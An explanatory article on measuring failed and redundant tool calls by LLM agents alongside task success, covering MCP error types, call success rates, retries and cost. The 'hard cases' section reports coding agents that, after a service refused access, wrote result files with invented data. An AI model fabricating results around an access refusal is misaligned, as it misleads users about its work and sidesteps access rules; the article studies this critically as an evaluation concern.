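# Failed and redundant tool calls in LLM agents, and how to measure them alongside task success

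## How agents use tools and how their success is scored

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task by operating other software. The model can only read and write text, so to open a file, search the web or query a database, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The harness, which is the software around the model, executes the request and returns the result. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do agents that handle customer requests or search large document collections.

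Most benchmarks score only whether the final answer is right or whether the files and databases end up in the right state. Two agents can therefore earn the same score even if one makes a few successful, useful calls and the other runs into errors, opens the same file twice and searches for things it never uses. Some of the second agent's calls fail, meaning that the tool or harness rejects them or they return an error. Others are redundant, meaning that they execute but add nothing the task needed.

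### The agent loop

A run, one attempt at one task, begins when the harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, its reply contains a structured request with the tool's name and arguments (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The harness executes the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. The model then either issues another call or gives its final answer.

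Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write this loop as a rule for how the model's input grows. Leaving out formatting, it is

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, z_i \,\|\, o_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the context, meaning all the text accumulated before the model's $i$-th reply, $z_i$ is the reply (reasoning, messages to the user and tool calls), $o_i$ is what the tools returned, and the double bar means concatenation. Each reply is one round. A single round may issue several calls, so a run can have more calls than rounds. The last round of a run that ends normally issues no calls.

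The harness can keep a full log because everything passes through it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this record of outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results a "transcript"; research papers often call it a "trajectory". The log shows which tools the model called, in what order, with what arguments and what came back, but someone has to judge whether the task needed each call.

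### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host runs a separate client to maintain the connection to each server. The client sends `tools/list` to get each tool's name, description and a schema that defines the permitted arguments, and `tools/call` to invoke a tool. In the overview's example, the client calls `weather_current` with the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". The location is required, and the units default to metric.

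The tool returns its result as text or other content. In the Model Context Protocol's tools specification, the `isError` flag marks a result as a tool error, such as a date in the wrong format, while a malformed request produces a separate protocol error. The specification also advises clients to log tool use.

The shared format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives logs from different agents comparable fields, which helps anyone measuring tool use. MCP is also widely used. In its July 2026 release post, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But MCP does not dictate how an application uses its model or manages the context, and a result without an error flag may still be useless.

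### From a run to a score

A checker marks each run as a pass or a fail. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For coding tasks, the checker can be a test suite. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. When a program can't check the answer, another model or a person grades it.

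*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate script to check each of its 108 tasks, which span 32 applications. In one task, the agent must find students' homework in an email inbox, run each Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course system, using the latest submission from any student who sent several. These scripts check only the end state, not how the agent reached it.

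Checkers also score some runs incorrectly. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in an airline's policy, but failed the test as written.

The task success rate is the share of tasks that pass. Since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, evaluators often run each task several times and report two further numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k do. For a task with success probability $p$ on each independent run,

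$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.75$ and three runs, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k suits tasks where one good solution is enough, such as proposing several code patches and keeping the one that works, while pass^k suits tasks where the agent must succeed every time, such as customer service.

The best model that Li and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had an average success rate of 38.6%, a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. If the model had had the same 38.6% chance of solving every task, pass@3 would have been about 77% and pass^3 about 6%. The tasks therefore differed a good deal in difficulty, and the model solved some of them reliably and others hardly ever. This variation can be seen in pass@k and pass^k but not in the average success rate.

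Neither of them measures the steps an agent took. In the same results, GPT-5 succeeded on 30.6% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet on 29.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. GPT-5 averaged 18.7 turns and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 27.3, about 46% more. The turn counts include failed runs and don't show whether the extra turns came from errors, repetition or careful checking.

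Some evaluators record more than whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's sample test configurations track the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) alongside the graders. The UK's AI Security Institute analyses logs as well as outcomes, partly because a bug in the test environment can make an agent fail, so the pass rate alone can understate its ability.

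### Why a call costs more than itself

The model keeps no memory between rounds. The harness has to send the whole context again each time, so a tool result that enters the context early is part of the input to every later round. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) works out what this does to the total. If each of $n$ turns adds $t$ tokens and the system always resends the full history, the input tokens over the whole conversation come to

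$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} kt = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Total input is $55t$ over ten turns and $210t$ over twenty, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same growth in a commercial product, where each new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls. InfoQ (2026) quotes it as calling the amount of data sent over a conversation "quadratic".

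Caching reduces this cost. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that when a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider bills that part at a lower, cached price. The discount is large, but agents reread so much text that the total can still be high. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) broke down the cost of thousands of runs and found that rereading cached context accounted for up to 73% of the cost in long real-world sessions.

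Their price list shows how much a single call adds to the bill. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, they paid 2.75 dollars per million tokens to put new input into the cache, 0.11 dollars to read it back and 11 dollars for output. Each call needs another round to deal with its result. If the context already holds 100,000 tokens, rereading it for that round costs 1.1 cents, as much as generating 1,000 tokens of output, even if the call is one short line. A 2,000-token result costs another 0.55 cents to store and 0.022 cents to reread in each later round, so after 25 more rounds the rereading has cost as much as the storing. One of the public datasets that Park and colleagues used averages 84 steps per session.

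When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar context sizes, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. The model rereads its context only once for all the calls it issues in the same round, which is one reason to count calls and rounds separately. Park and colleagues also found that agents never used 36% of tool outputs, counting a line of output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This measure will miss some outputs that helped by ruling something out.

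Deleting a useless result afterwards also costs money, because it changes the beginning of the prompt and the provider bills everything after the change again at the higher price. Leaving the result in place costs money too, and it may also worsen the model's reasoning. *Context Compaction Theory* points to evidence of "context rot", a decline in reasoning quality as a model's context grows.

Yuan and colleagues ran two open-weight models on their own servers and found that, with caching working well, generating new text took 91.0% to 98.6% of the models' running time. Rereading was a small part of the rest. An extra call still takes time, mostly for the model to write it and for the tool to respond, and some agents make many extra calls. In the same study, a Gemma model with reasoning turned off attempted 2,757 file edits on a set of data-analytics tasks, and 95.4% failed. It averaged 108.8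 turns per task, compared with 18.0 with reasoning turned on, and its longest run was 786 turns.

### The argument for reporting more than success

The case for looking at failed and redundant calls can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Runs with the same outcome differ in how many of their calls fail or are redundant.
2. The difference matters to the people who pay for the agent or rely on it.
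3. A metric can capture the difference validly, so that a worse score reflects worse tool use and not some accident of the task, the tools or the log.

Therefore evaluations should not report task success alone.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) show three runs of one task from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several tools. All three runs reach the correct answer, but they use 15, 3 and 7 calls. Ye, Yao and colleagues also examined 221 GAIA runs step by step and judged that 82.8% contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with an adjacent one. Some of those 221 runs ended in wrong answers, so the figure alone does not show how much waste successful runs contain.

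Cost is the clearest reason to think the difference matters, but a failed call is not necessarily a loss. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's overall success rate and how often its calls returned execution errors. They suggest that models may learn how a tool works from its error messages. Yet for most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them. These results are compatible, because hard tasks may produce both more errors and more wrong answers, in which case the errors would be more a symptom of difficulty than a cause of failure.

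Validity is probably the hardest of the three to establish. A judge who reads a finished log can see that a search found nothing useful, but the agent could not know this before it searched. A raw count of calls also penalises an agent that rereads a document before making an irreversible payment. Some proposed metrics use only the log, while others, such as the one in TAE-Bench, depend on whether each call obtained new evidence or prepared for it. Evaluators can report failed and redundant calls next to the success rate without combining the measures into one score or training agents to make fewer such calls.

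### Two runs of one task

In an invented example for comparing the metrics, an employee has filed an expense claim with a receipt, and an agent must work out how much of the claim the company's policy allows. Run A and Run B both submit the right amount. The final submission does not count as a tool call.

| Call | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open claim: succeeds | Open claim: succeeds |
| 2 | Open receipt: succeeds | Open receipt at a wrong path: error |
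| 3 | Query policy: succeeds | List folder: succeeds, reveals the right file name |
| 4 | Calculate: succeeds | Open receipt: succeeds |
| 5 | | Open receipt again, identical call: succeeds |
| 6 | | Query policy: timeout |
| 7 | | Same query again: succeeds |
| 8 | | Web search: returns nothing of use |
| 9 | | Calculate: succeeds |
| 10 | | Open claim again, identical call: succeeds |

All four of Run A's calls are necessary for the task. Run B does the same work in calls 1, 4, 7 and 9, with six other calls in between and after. Both runs pass a checker that compares the submitted amount with the correct one.

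The six extra calls happened for different reasons. The wrong path in call 2 looks like the agent's own mistake, but the timeout in call 6 may have had nothing to do with the agent. Call 3 is harder to classify because Run A did not need to list the folder, but after call 2 failed, listing it was a sensible way to find the receipt.

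## What counts as a failed call

Two of Run B's ten calls failed because call 2 used a wrong path and call 6 timed out. Silent failures, which return normally but with wrong or useless content, do not count as failed calls.

### The layers at which a call can fail

| Layer | Example | What an MCP log shows | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The model calls a tool that does not exist | Protocol error | Agent |
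| Request format | The request lacks a required field | Protocol error | Agent or harness |
| Arguments | The departure date is in the past | Tool execution error | Agent, or poor documentation |
| Execution | The file is missing, or the order is too old to refund | Tool execution error | Agent or environment |
| Availability | The server times out or is down | Tool execution error, protocol error or no reply | Environment |
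| Permission | The user declines the call, or the service forbids access | Tool execution error, or a rejection by the harness | Whoever set the access rules |
| Content | A query for a refund's status returns the word "tuna" | Normal result | Environment |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sorts errors into two groups. Protocol errors include malformed requests, unknown tool names and server errors. Tool execution errors, which carry the `isError` flag, include invalid arguments, failures of an outside service and requests that break a business rule.

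The grouping affects what information the model gets about a failure. Client software should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but passing on protocol errors is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees".

The boundary between the groups moved in 2025. Until then, the specification listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, so developers could classify a bad date as either. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schema can require the format dd/mm/yyyy but cannot require a future date. The coding assistant Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same request three times, because the model received no explanation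 of why the call had failed. Under the accepted change, all invalid argument values count as tool execution errors. The number of protocol errors in an evaluator's logs may therefore fall after the change even if the agents make the same mistakes.

The harness also determines how much an error affects the outcome. Li and colleagues built their harness on an OpenAI software kit that by default ended the run if the model called a nonexistent tool or a tool returned an error. With that default, a single failed call could have made the whole task fail. They changed it so that the model receives the error and carries on.

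### Separating the agent's mistakes from the environment's

The layer where a call fails is evidence of who caused the failure, but not proof. An unknown tool name is usually the agent's mistake, and Li and colleagues attribute such errors to hallucination or forgetting. But an MCP server may change its list of tools during a run, so a name that was valid at the start can be unknown by the end.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark, ToolBench-X, out of faults that belong to the environment. They wrote 1,106 tasks with working tools and then planted one of five kinds of fault in each:

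- The tool's real arguments or outputs no longer match its documentation.
- Software between the agent and the tool drops or alters an argument.
- The tool times out or crashes.
- The output arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources are incomplete or contradict each other.

Every task still had at least one route to the correct answer, such as retrying or checking another source. In an ordinary log, some of these faults would look like mistakes by the agent. For example, if a tool's argument was renamed but the documentation still gives the old name, an agent that follows the documentation gets an invalid-argument error.

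An agent and its environment can also share responsibility for a failure. The MCP specification describes a tool that creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier that expires after 24 hours of inactivity. A later call with the expired identifier fails, although the agent could have read about the limit in the tool's description. In Run B, the wrong path was the agent's mistake if it guessed the path, but not if the claim record contained an outdated one. A table of failures by layer is more informative than a single total, but an evaluator who wants to assign blame has to read the log or control the environment.

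### Silent failures

Counting errors misses silent failures because the log doesn't flag them, yet they may do more harm than explicit errors. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see all the tools at once and has to search for the ones it needs. *PlanBench-XL* replaced some of those needed tools with substitutes, while leaving at least one other way to solve each task. Some substitutes returned an explicit error such as "endpoint unavailable". Others returned an impossible value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. A third group did something related but different, such as looking up an order's status instead of its refund status.

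To compare the three, they kept the replaced tools the same and changed only how the substitutes behaved. All four models in this test were least accurate with the impossible values. An error message gives an agent a reason to try another approach, but an agent that doesn't notice a wrong value can pass it on to later calls.

In ToolBench-X, by contrast, unexpected output formats were the easiest fault to handle. They too can come without an error message, but the twelve models averaged 58.1% on those tasks, compared with about 33% on tasks where tools timed out or crashed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between fault types. A plausible explanation is that a model can still read the right number when it comes with an added unit or inside another field, whereas a wrong value leaves the model without the information it needs.

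Software can catch some silent failures. An MCP tool may declare an output schema, which defines the permitted structure of its results, and clients should check results against it. A schema that requires a number would reject the word "tuna", but one that requires only text would accept it. No schema can detect a plausible but outdated price.

### Call success rate and related measures

Let $N_i$ be the number of calls the agent attempted in run $i$ and $S_i$ the number that succeeded. The call success rate of the run is

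$$\text{CSR}_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

Run A scores 4/4 (100%) and Run B scores 8/10 (80%). One can also report the attempt-success gap, $N_i - S_i$, which is the number of failed calls. It is 0 for Run A and 2 for Run B. The gap tends to grow with the length of the run. Two failures give the same gap in a run of 100 calls as in a run of four, although the call success rates are 98% and 50%.

Redundant calls raise the call success rate if they succeed. Run B's repeated receipt, useless web search and repeated claim all count as successes, which raises its rate from 71% (five of seven calls) to 80% (eight of ten). The Execution Quality metric partly offsets this by averaging call success with a score for using few calls.

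Liu and colleagues measure narrower kinds of failure. Their invalid tool call rate (ITCR) counts calls that break the rules of the environment: the harness cannot parse them, they use a tool the agent has not yet found, their argument names don't match, or they need information the agent has not yet obtained. Their untrusted input rejection rate (UIRR) counts calls that the environment rejects because an argument came from an unreliable tool. With $C_i$ for the number of tool-call rounds in run $i$, each of which contains exactly one call,

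$$\text{ITCR} = \frac{\sum_i N_i^{\text{inv}}}{\sum_i C_i}, \qquad \text{UIRR} = \frac{\sum_i N_i^{\text{untr}}}{\sum_i C_i}$$

In their worked example, an agent starts with a user's ID and needs the status of a refund. It makes six calls, three of which return the order, the return request and the refund status. Of the other three, one is invalid, one gets a value from an unreliable tool, and one tries to use that value and is rejected. ITCR and UIRR are both 1/6, or 16.7%. The call success rate is 4/6 because the unreliable tool returned normally, or 3/6 if the evaluator counts that silent failure as a failed call.

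Neither of these rates would include the timeout in Run B. In PlanBench-XL, an agent may not use information it has not obtained, so the wrong path would count as invalid only if the agent had guessed it. Run B's ITCR is 10% if the agent guessed and 0% if it did not, while its call success rate is 80% either way. UIRR comes closest to measuring the effects of silent failures. It averaged 12.0% when the substitutes returned impossible values, compared with 9.7% for explicit errors and 9.9% for misleading tools. But evaluators can compute it only if they know in advance which tools are unreliable. Liu and colleagues planted the unreliable tools themselves, while a company studying its own agent's logs usually has no list of them.

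#### Pooling calls or averaging tasks

The same runs can produce very different rates depending on how the evaluator combines them. For $T$ runs, the pooled rate and the average per run are

$$\text{CSR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad \text{CSR}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

For Runs A and B together, the pooled rate is 12/14, or 86%, and the average is 90%. The difference is much larger when one run goes badly wrong. Suppose nine runs look like Run A, and in a tenth the agent makes 100 calls and 90 fail. The pooled rate is then 46/136, or 34%, but the average is 91%. The Gemma model's run of 786 turns is a real example of such a run.

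The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen call succeeded, which suits questions about cost or server load. The average describes a typical task. A run without any calls has no rate, so the evaluator has to decide whether to leave it out of the average. Liu and colleagues pool all calls for both of their rates, so a few long runs can dominate a model's score.

#### Calls that never reach the log

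The rate also depends on which attempts the evaluator counts. If Run B's harness had checked file paths and rejected call 2 itself, an evaluator who counts only executed calls would find eight successes in nine, or 89%. Some frameworks also retry failed calls without involving the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) mentions a component that does this in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. If such a component had repeated the timed-out query, the log might show calls 6 and 7 as one successful call. With both changes, Run B would score eight out of eight, or 100% instead of 80%, even though the model had written the same wrong path.

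The traffic can also contain more requests than the model made calls. Since July 2026, an MCP server may answer a call by asking for more input, such as the user's GitHub name, and the client then sends the request again with the answer attached. This produces two requests, the first without a result, from a single call by the model. For these reasons, it is best to count the calls the model issued, including those the harness rejected, and to report the rejected calls separately. Without this information, call success rates from two harnesses are hard to compare.

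### Hard cases

**A search that correctly finds nothing.** In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet had to find the best of several saved versions of a model. It searched for files with "result" and later "accuracy" in their names, and both searches returned "No matches found". These calls succeeded because no such files existed, and the agent then ran the evaluation script itself. But tools differ in how they report an empty result. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide for Python developers, gives the example of a tool that looks up a book's author and raises an error if the book isn't in the catalogue. The same fruitless lookup could therefore be logged as a success with one tool and a failure with another. An empty result can also be a silent failure, for example if the search index is broken, and the agent may receive the same text as it would from a working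 search that found nothing.

An agent sometimes opens a configuration file to check whether it exists. If the file is absent, the tool returns an error and the call counts as failed, although the agent has learned what it wanted to know. Listing the folder first would have avoided the error but not saved a call. The call success rate therefore depends partly on an agent's style. Woo and colleagues class missing files and failed commands as "ambiguous" errors because the right response depends on the context.

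A tool call can partly succeed. When Claude 4 Sonnet ran the evaluation script on the first saved version, the script returned scores for twelve benchmarks and "Error" for three. The log marks part of the output as an error. Li and colleagues had deliberately put simple syntax errors into the code, so the agent needed this output to find out what to repair. A yes-or-no measure has to count the call as a failure or a success, and neither describes it well.

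When a payment call times out, the agent has received no answer in time, but the payment may have gone through. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout does not establish that an action failed, and that repeating the call may carry it out twice. For tools that change something, the agent has to check whether the change happened before anyone can count the call as failed.

If a service refuses access, the call counts as failed, even though the agent may have had no way of knowing about the restriction. The right next step is usually to stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues tested this with Qwen Code, a coding agent, on six small tasks in which a data service refused access. Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and made 7.7 requests on average. Qwen3-32B reported it in 50% and made 3.8 requests. In the remaining runs, the agent wrote a result file with invented data. When the researchers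 added a note explaining that retrying would not help, both models made a single request and reported the problem in all twelve runs. The percentages are uncertain because there were so few tasks. Call success rate would favor an agent that invents the data without calling the service, and so has no failed calls, over an honest agent that has one. Evaluators should record refusals separately, because working around a refusal is a matter of conduct, not efficiency.

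### Whether failed calls predict failed tasks

Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between execution errors and success across models. Within most models, however, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. The comparison across models covers only 17 model configurations, so a correlation has to be about 0.48 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Li and colleagues suspect that calls to nonexistent tools affect the score more, and the leading models made few of them.

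These findings are consistent if models differ in how well they recover from errors. Suppose Model X makes errors in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds in 20 of those 60, while Model Y makes errors in 30 of 100 runs and succeeds in 5 of those 30. If both succeed in half of their error-free runs, each has 40 successes in total (20 + 20 for Model X and 5 + 35 for Model Y). The two models then have the same success rate, although Model X makes errors in twice as many runs. For both models, runs with errors succeed less often than runs without them.

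Task difficulty alone can also produce a large difference in success rate between one model's runs with errors and its runs without them. Suppose a model attempts 50 easy tasks, each with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of at least one error, and 50 hard tasks, each with a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of at least one error. If errors don't affect success within either group, the 50 runs with errors (10 easy, 40 hard) produce 8 + 8 = 16 successes, or 32%. The 50 runs without errors (40 easy, 10 hard) produce 32 + 2 = 34 successes, or 68%, which is 36 points higher.

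Task length has a similar effect. If each call has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one error is 23% in a run of five calls and 87% in a run of forty. Li and colleagues also found that tasks averaging more turns generally had lower success rates, although the middle and longest thirds of their tasks were about equally hard. Comparing runs of the same task by the same model would remove much of this problem, and their data would allow it because they ran each model three times on every task.

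The relationship is similarly loose in PlanBench-XL, where the correlation between ITCR and accuracy across ten models was −0.443. Liu and colleagues conclude that models that often make invalid calls are much less likely to complete the task, but with only ten models, this correlation could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.2). Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same share of invalid calls, 6.1% and 6.3%, yet Qwen3-8B solved none of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. GPT-5.4-Mini made invalid calls 51.7% of the time and solved only 3.1%. A low rate of invalid calls is therefore weak evidence that an agent can complete the tasks, though a very high rate is a bad sign.

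The best evidence that faults cause failures comes from experiments that run the same tasks with and without faults. Tian and colleagues did this with five models on 200 ToolBench-X tasks, and accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the planted faults. Some of the faults produced no error message, so the drop reflects the effect of unreliable tools in general, not only of failed calls.

### What agents do after an error

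Tian and colleagues also looked at what each of their twelve models did immediately after its first failed call. The models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs and stopped in fewer than 12%. In most of the other runs, they switched to something else. These figures do not distinguish between repeating the identical call and correcting its arguments, although that difference partly determines whether a retry is wasteful.

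Neither retrying nor switching went with higher accuracy. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both retried often, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 51.3% of tasks, the most of any model, while GPT-4o solved 35.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched more often and ranked in the middle on accuracy. Tian and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the agent's response suits the fault. Retrying helps with a brief outage but not with a tool whose arguments have changed.

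As a test of what was holding the agents back, the five models received further help on tasks they had failed. A short description of what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten more rounds without an explanation raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84% with the description and 52% with the extra rounds. Most of the failed tasks were evidently within the models' ability once they knew what the problem was. Real tools seldom come with such a description, though, so the larger gain indicates what better diagnosis could achieve rather than what a simple change to the harness would bring.

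Tian and colleagues classified 48.6% of failed runs as "ineffective continuation", meaning the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error but did not recover. In another 26.7%, the agent gave up early or returned an invalid answer.

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way a harness presents an error changes what the model does next, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished three kinds of error, each with a clear correct response. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable error, such as an empty field, it should correct the value. If access is forbidden, it should stop and tell the user.

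The paper's first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. It had four versions of the conversation for each scenario and each of three kinds of error, or 720 conversations per model. The error either stayed in the tool's message, where a harness normally puts it, or appeared as a note in the user's message, with the failed call removed. The study tested both placements with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

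When the error appeared in the tool's message without guidance, five of the six models in the main experiment each retried after at most 37% of temporary failures, and one of the five never retried. When the same error appeared in a note, still without guidance, these five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. When the guidance was identical, four of the six models did better with the note than with the tool's message, and none did significantly worse.

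With the note, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools when it should have stopped. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. When the researchers put the instruction in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

The first study moved the error and deleted the failed call at the same time, so a second study separated the two changes. It compared deleting the failed call with keeping it and adding the note in a new user message. Keeping the call was better by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones, but without the Llama models the average difference was close to zero. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, in 2% when the failed call was deleted, and in 100% when the call was kept and the note followed.

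The researchers also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions and tested a smaller and a larger model. Keeping the failed call and adding the note with guidance raised the share of correct responses by 34 percentage points for both models, to 56% and 58%. Some of this gain comes from the guidance, which states the correct response.

The low retry rates in these experiments are compatible with the 44% to 76% that Tian and colleagues found, because Woo and colleagues counted only identical repetitions after a temporary failure and tested mostly smaller models. Woo and colleagues' results do mean that the number of retries or failed calls in a log depends on the harness as well as the model. Changing where the harness puts the error text could alter an agent's call success rate even with the same model.

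The effect on completed tasks is less consistent. Woo and colleagues had the software that runs the model recognise and classify errors by itself and add the note. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised the success rate on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, although the software attached the correct guidance to only 29.8% of the errors. A version that always had the correct error type scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after several rounds of requests, the note made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change how a long task ends.

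## Redundant calls and retries in runs that succeed

Redundant calls are harder to find than failed ones because they return ordinary results instead of errors, so an evaluator has to compare each call with the rest of the run and with what the task needed. In Run B, the second look at the receipt (call 5), the fruitless web search (call 8) and the second look at the claim (call 10) may be redundant. Call 7 also repeats an earlier call word for word, but the earlier call had timed out.

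### Kinds of redundancy and retry

| Kind | What the agent does | Example from the expense task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Makes a successful call again with the same arguments | Opens the same receipt twice in a row |
| Near-repeat | Rewords a call and gets the same result | Searches the policy for "hotel limit", then for "limit for hotels" |
| Known fact by another route | Uses a different tool to get information it already has | Looks up in a database the amount it has just read on the receipt |
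| Mergeable calls | Splits up what one call could have done | Opens five policy pages one by one, although the tool accepts a range |
| Aimless search | Looks for information the task does not need | Searches the web for reviews of the hotel |
| Blind retry | Repeats a failed call unchanged, with no reason to expect a different result | Tries the same wrong path again |
| Corrected retry | Changes the call in response to the error | Opens the receipt under the right file name |

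A corrected retry is normally a necessary call, and any waste lies in the failed attempt before it.

Published definitions of redundant calls differ. *ASTRA* (2026), which generates training data for agents, has a judge model give each call a 1 if it is necessary and a 0 if it is redundant. Pointless retries and calls with wrong arguments get a 0. Call 2 in Run B would therefore be both failed and redundant, and adding the two totals would count it twice. *ET-Agent* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, which repeat earlier content or go unused, from ineffective ones, which return something irrelevant. But its judge gives a single yes or no for the whole run, so Run B would get the same verdict whether it had one useless call or three.

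*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in how coding agents work, gives a definition closer to ordinary usage. It counts a call as a "duplicate step" if it is highly similar to an earlier call and nothing substantive has changed in between. It exempts reruns that validate a result, commands whose output changes over time, and deliberate batch work.

Whether a call is redundant also depends on which other calls the run contains. Calls 4 and 5 both open the receipt, so the agent could have dropped either one, but not both. The usual convention is to count the later one as redundant. Whether call 8 was aimless depends on what the agent knew at the time. If the policy it had just read was unclear about hotel taxes, searching the web was reasonable even though it didn't work.

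### When the same call is justified twice

Rereading a file makes sense if the file has changed or if the agent no longer has the earlier result, for instance because the harness has shortened the context. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ledger, a software layer that checks both conditions for coding agents. Ledger keeps a counter for each file that goes up whenever the agent edits it, and records the counter's value at each read. If the agent requests the same content again, the counter hasn't changed, and the earlier output is still in the context, Ledger blocks the call and refers the model to that output. If the agent then repeats the call, Ledger lets it through.

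Ledger treats tests more cautiously. Rerunning a failed test after an edit can produce new evidence, so Ledger does not interfere. If the agent reruns a test without editing anything first, Ledger still runs it but adds a note that the call may be a repeat.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.2% and cut its cost by 28.9%. For MiniMax M2.5, success rose from 75.8% to 81.0% and cost fell by 31.8%. This is good evidence that coding agents repeat work unnecessarily, since blocking some of their calls did not lower the overall success rate. Ledger also shows the model a summary of what it has read and changed. When Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the summary accounted for most of the savings, and checking the calls accounted for most of the additional solved tasks.

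Ledger's counters track only the agent's own edits. In Run B, the employee might amend the claim while the agent is working, and the agent could then find out only through call 10. A check like this can be worth making even if a change is very unlikely. Suppose it costs 1.1 cents, the price of rereading a 100,000-token context in the earlier example, and acting on an outdated claim would lose $200. The check pays for itself if the chance of a change is above 0.011/200, or about 1 in 18,000. A second check a few seconds later is harder to justify because the claim has had much less time to change.

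When an agent makes the same call twice in a row, the second call is reasonable if the first timed out without returning a result. It can be wasteful if the first succeeded, and it will almost certainly fail if the first failed because of a wrong path. An evaluator needs to see the results as well as the calls to tell these cases apart.

### Repeating a call that writes

Repeating a read wastes time and money, but repeating a booking or a payment can also do damage. A hotel booking can go through even though the call times out, so an agent that retries it may leave the traveller with two rooms. The log then shows one error followed by one success, as it would after a harmless retry, and a checker that only looks for a reservation passes the run.

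An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the approved amount of a claim to 120 dollars is idempotent, but paying out 120 dollars is not. Payment services often accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. This makes a retry safe if the harness sends the same key again. Without such a key, the agent has to check whether the first payment went through.

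A count of redundant calls gives a duplicate payment the same weight as a duplicate search, so evaluators should report repeated writes separately. Ledger makes a similar distinction by withholding only calls that read or search.

### What similarity rules catch and miss

The cheapest way to look for redundancy is to compare the calls with each other. Su and Wang (2026), in *LAMMI-Pathology*, do this for an agent that interprets images of tissue. Their tool redundancy rate is the share of all pairs of calls in a run that use the same tool with similar inputs. For a run with $n$ calls, where $t_i$ is the tool and $u_i$ the input of call $i$, it is

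$$R = \frac{\left|\{(i,j): i<j,\; t_i=t_j,\; \text{sim}(u_i,u_j)>0.7\}\right|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of elements two inputs share divided by the number that appear in either. If the elements are words, "hotel limit Berlin" and "hotel limit Berlin 2026" share three of four words, so their similarity is 0.75 and the pair counts.

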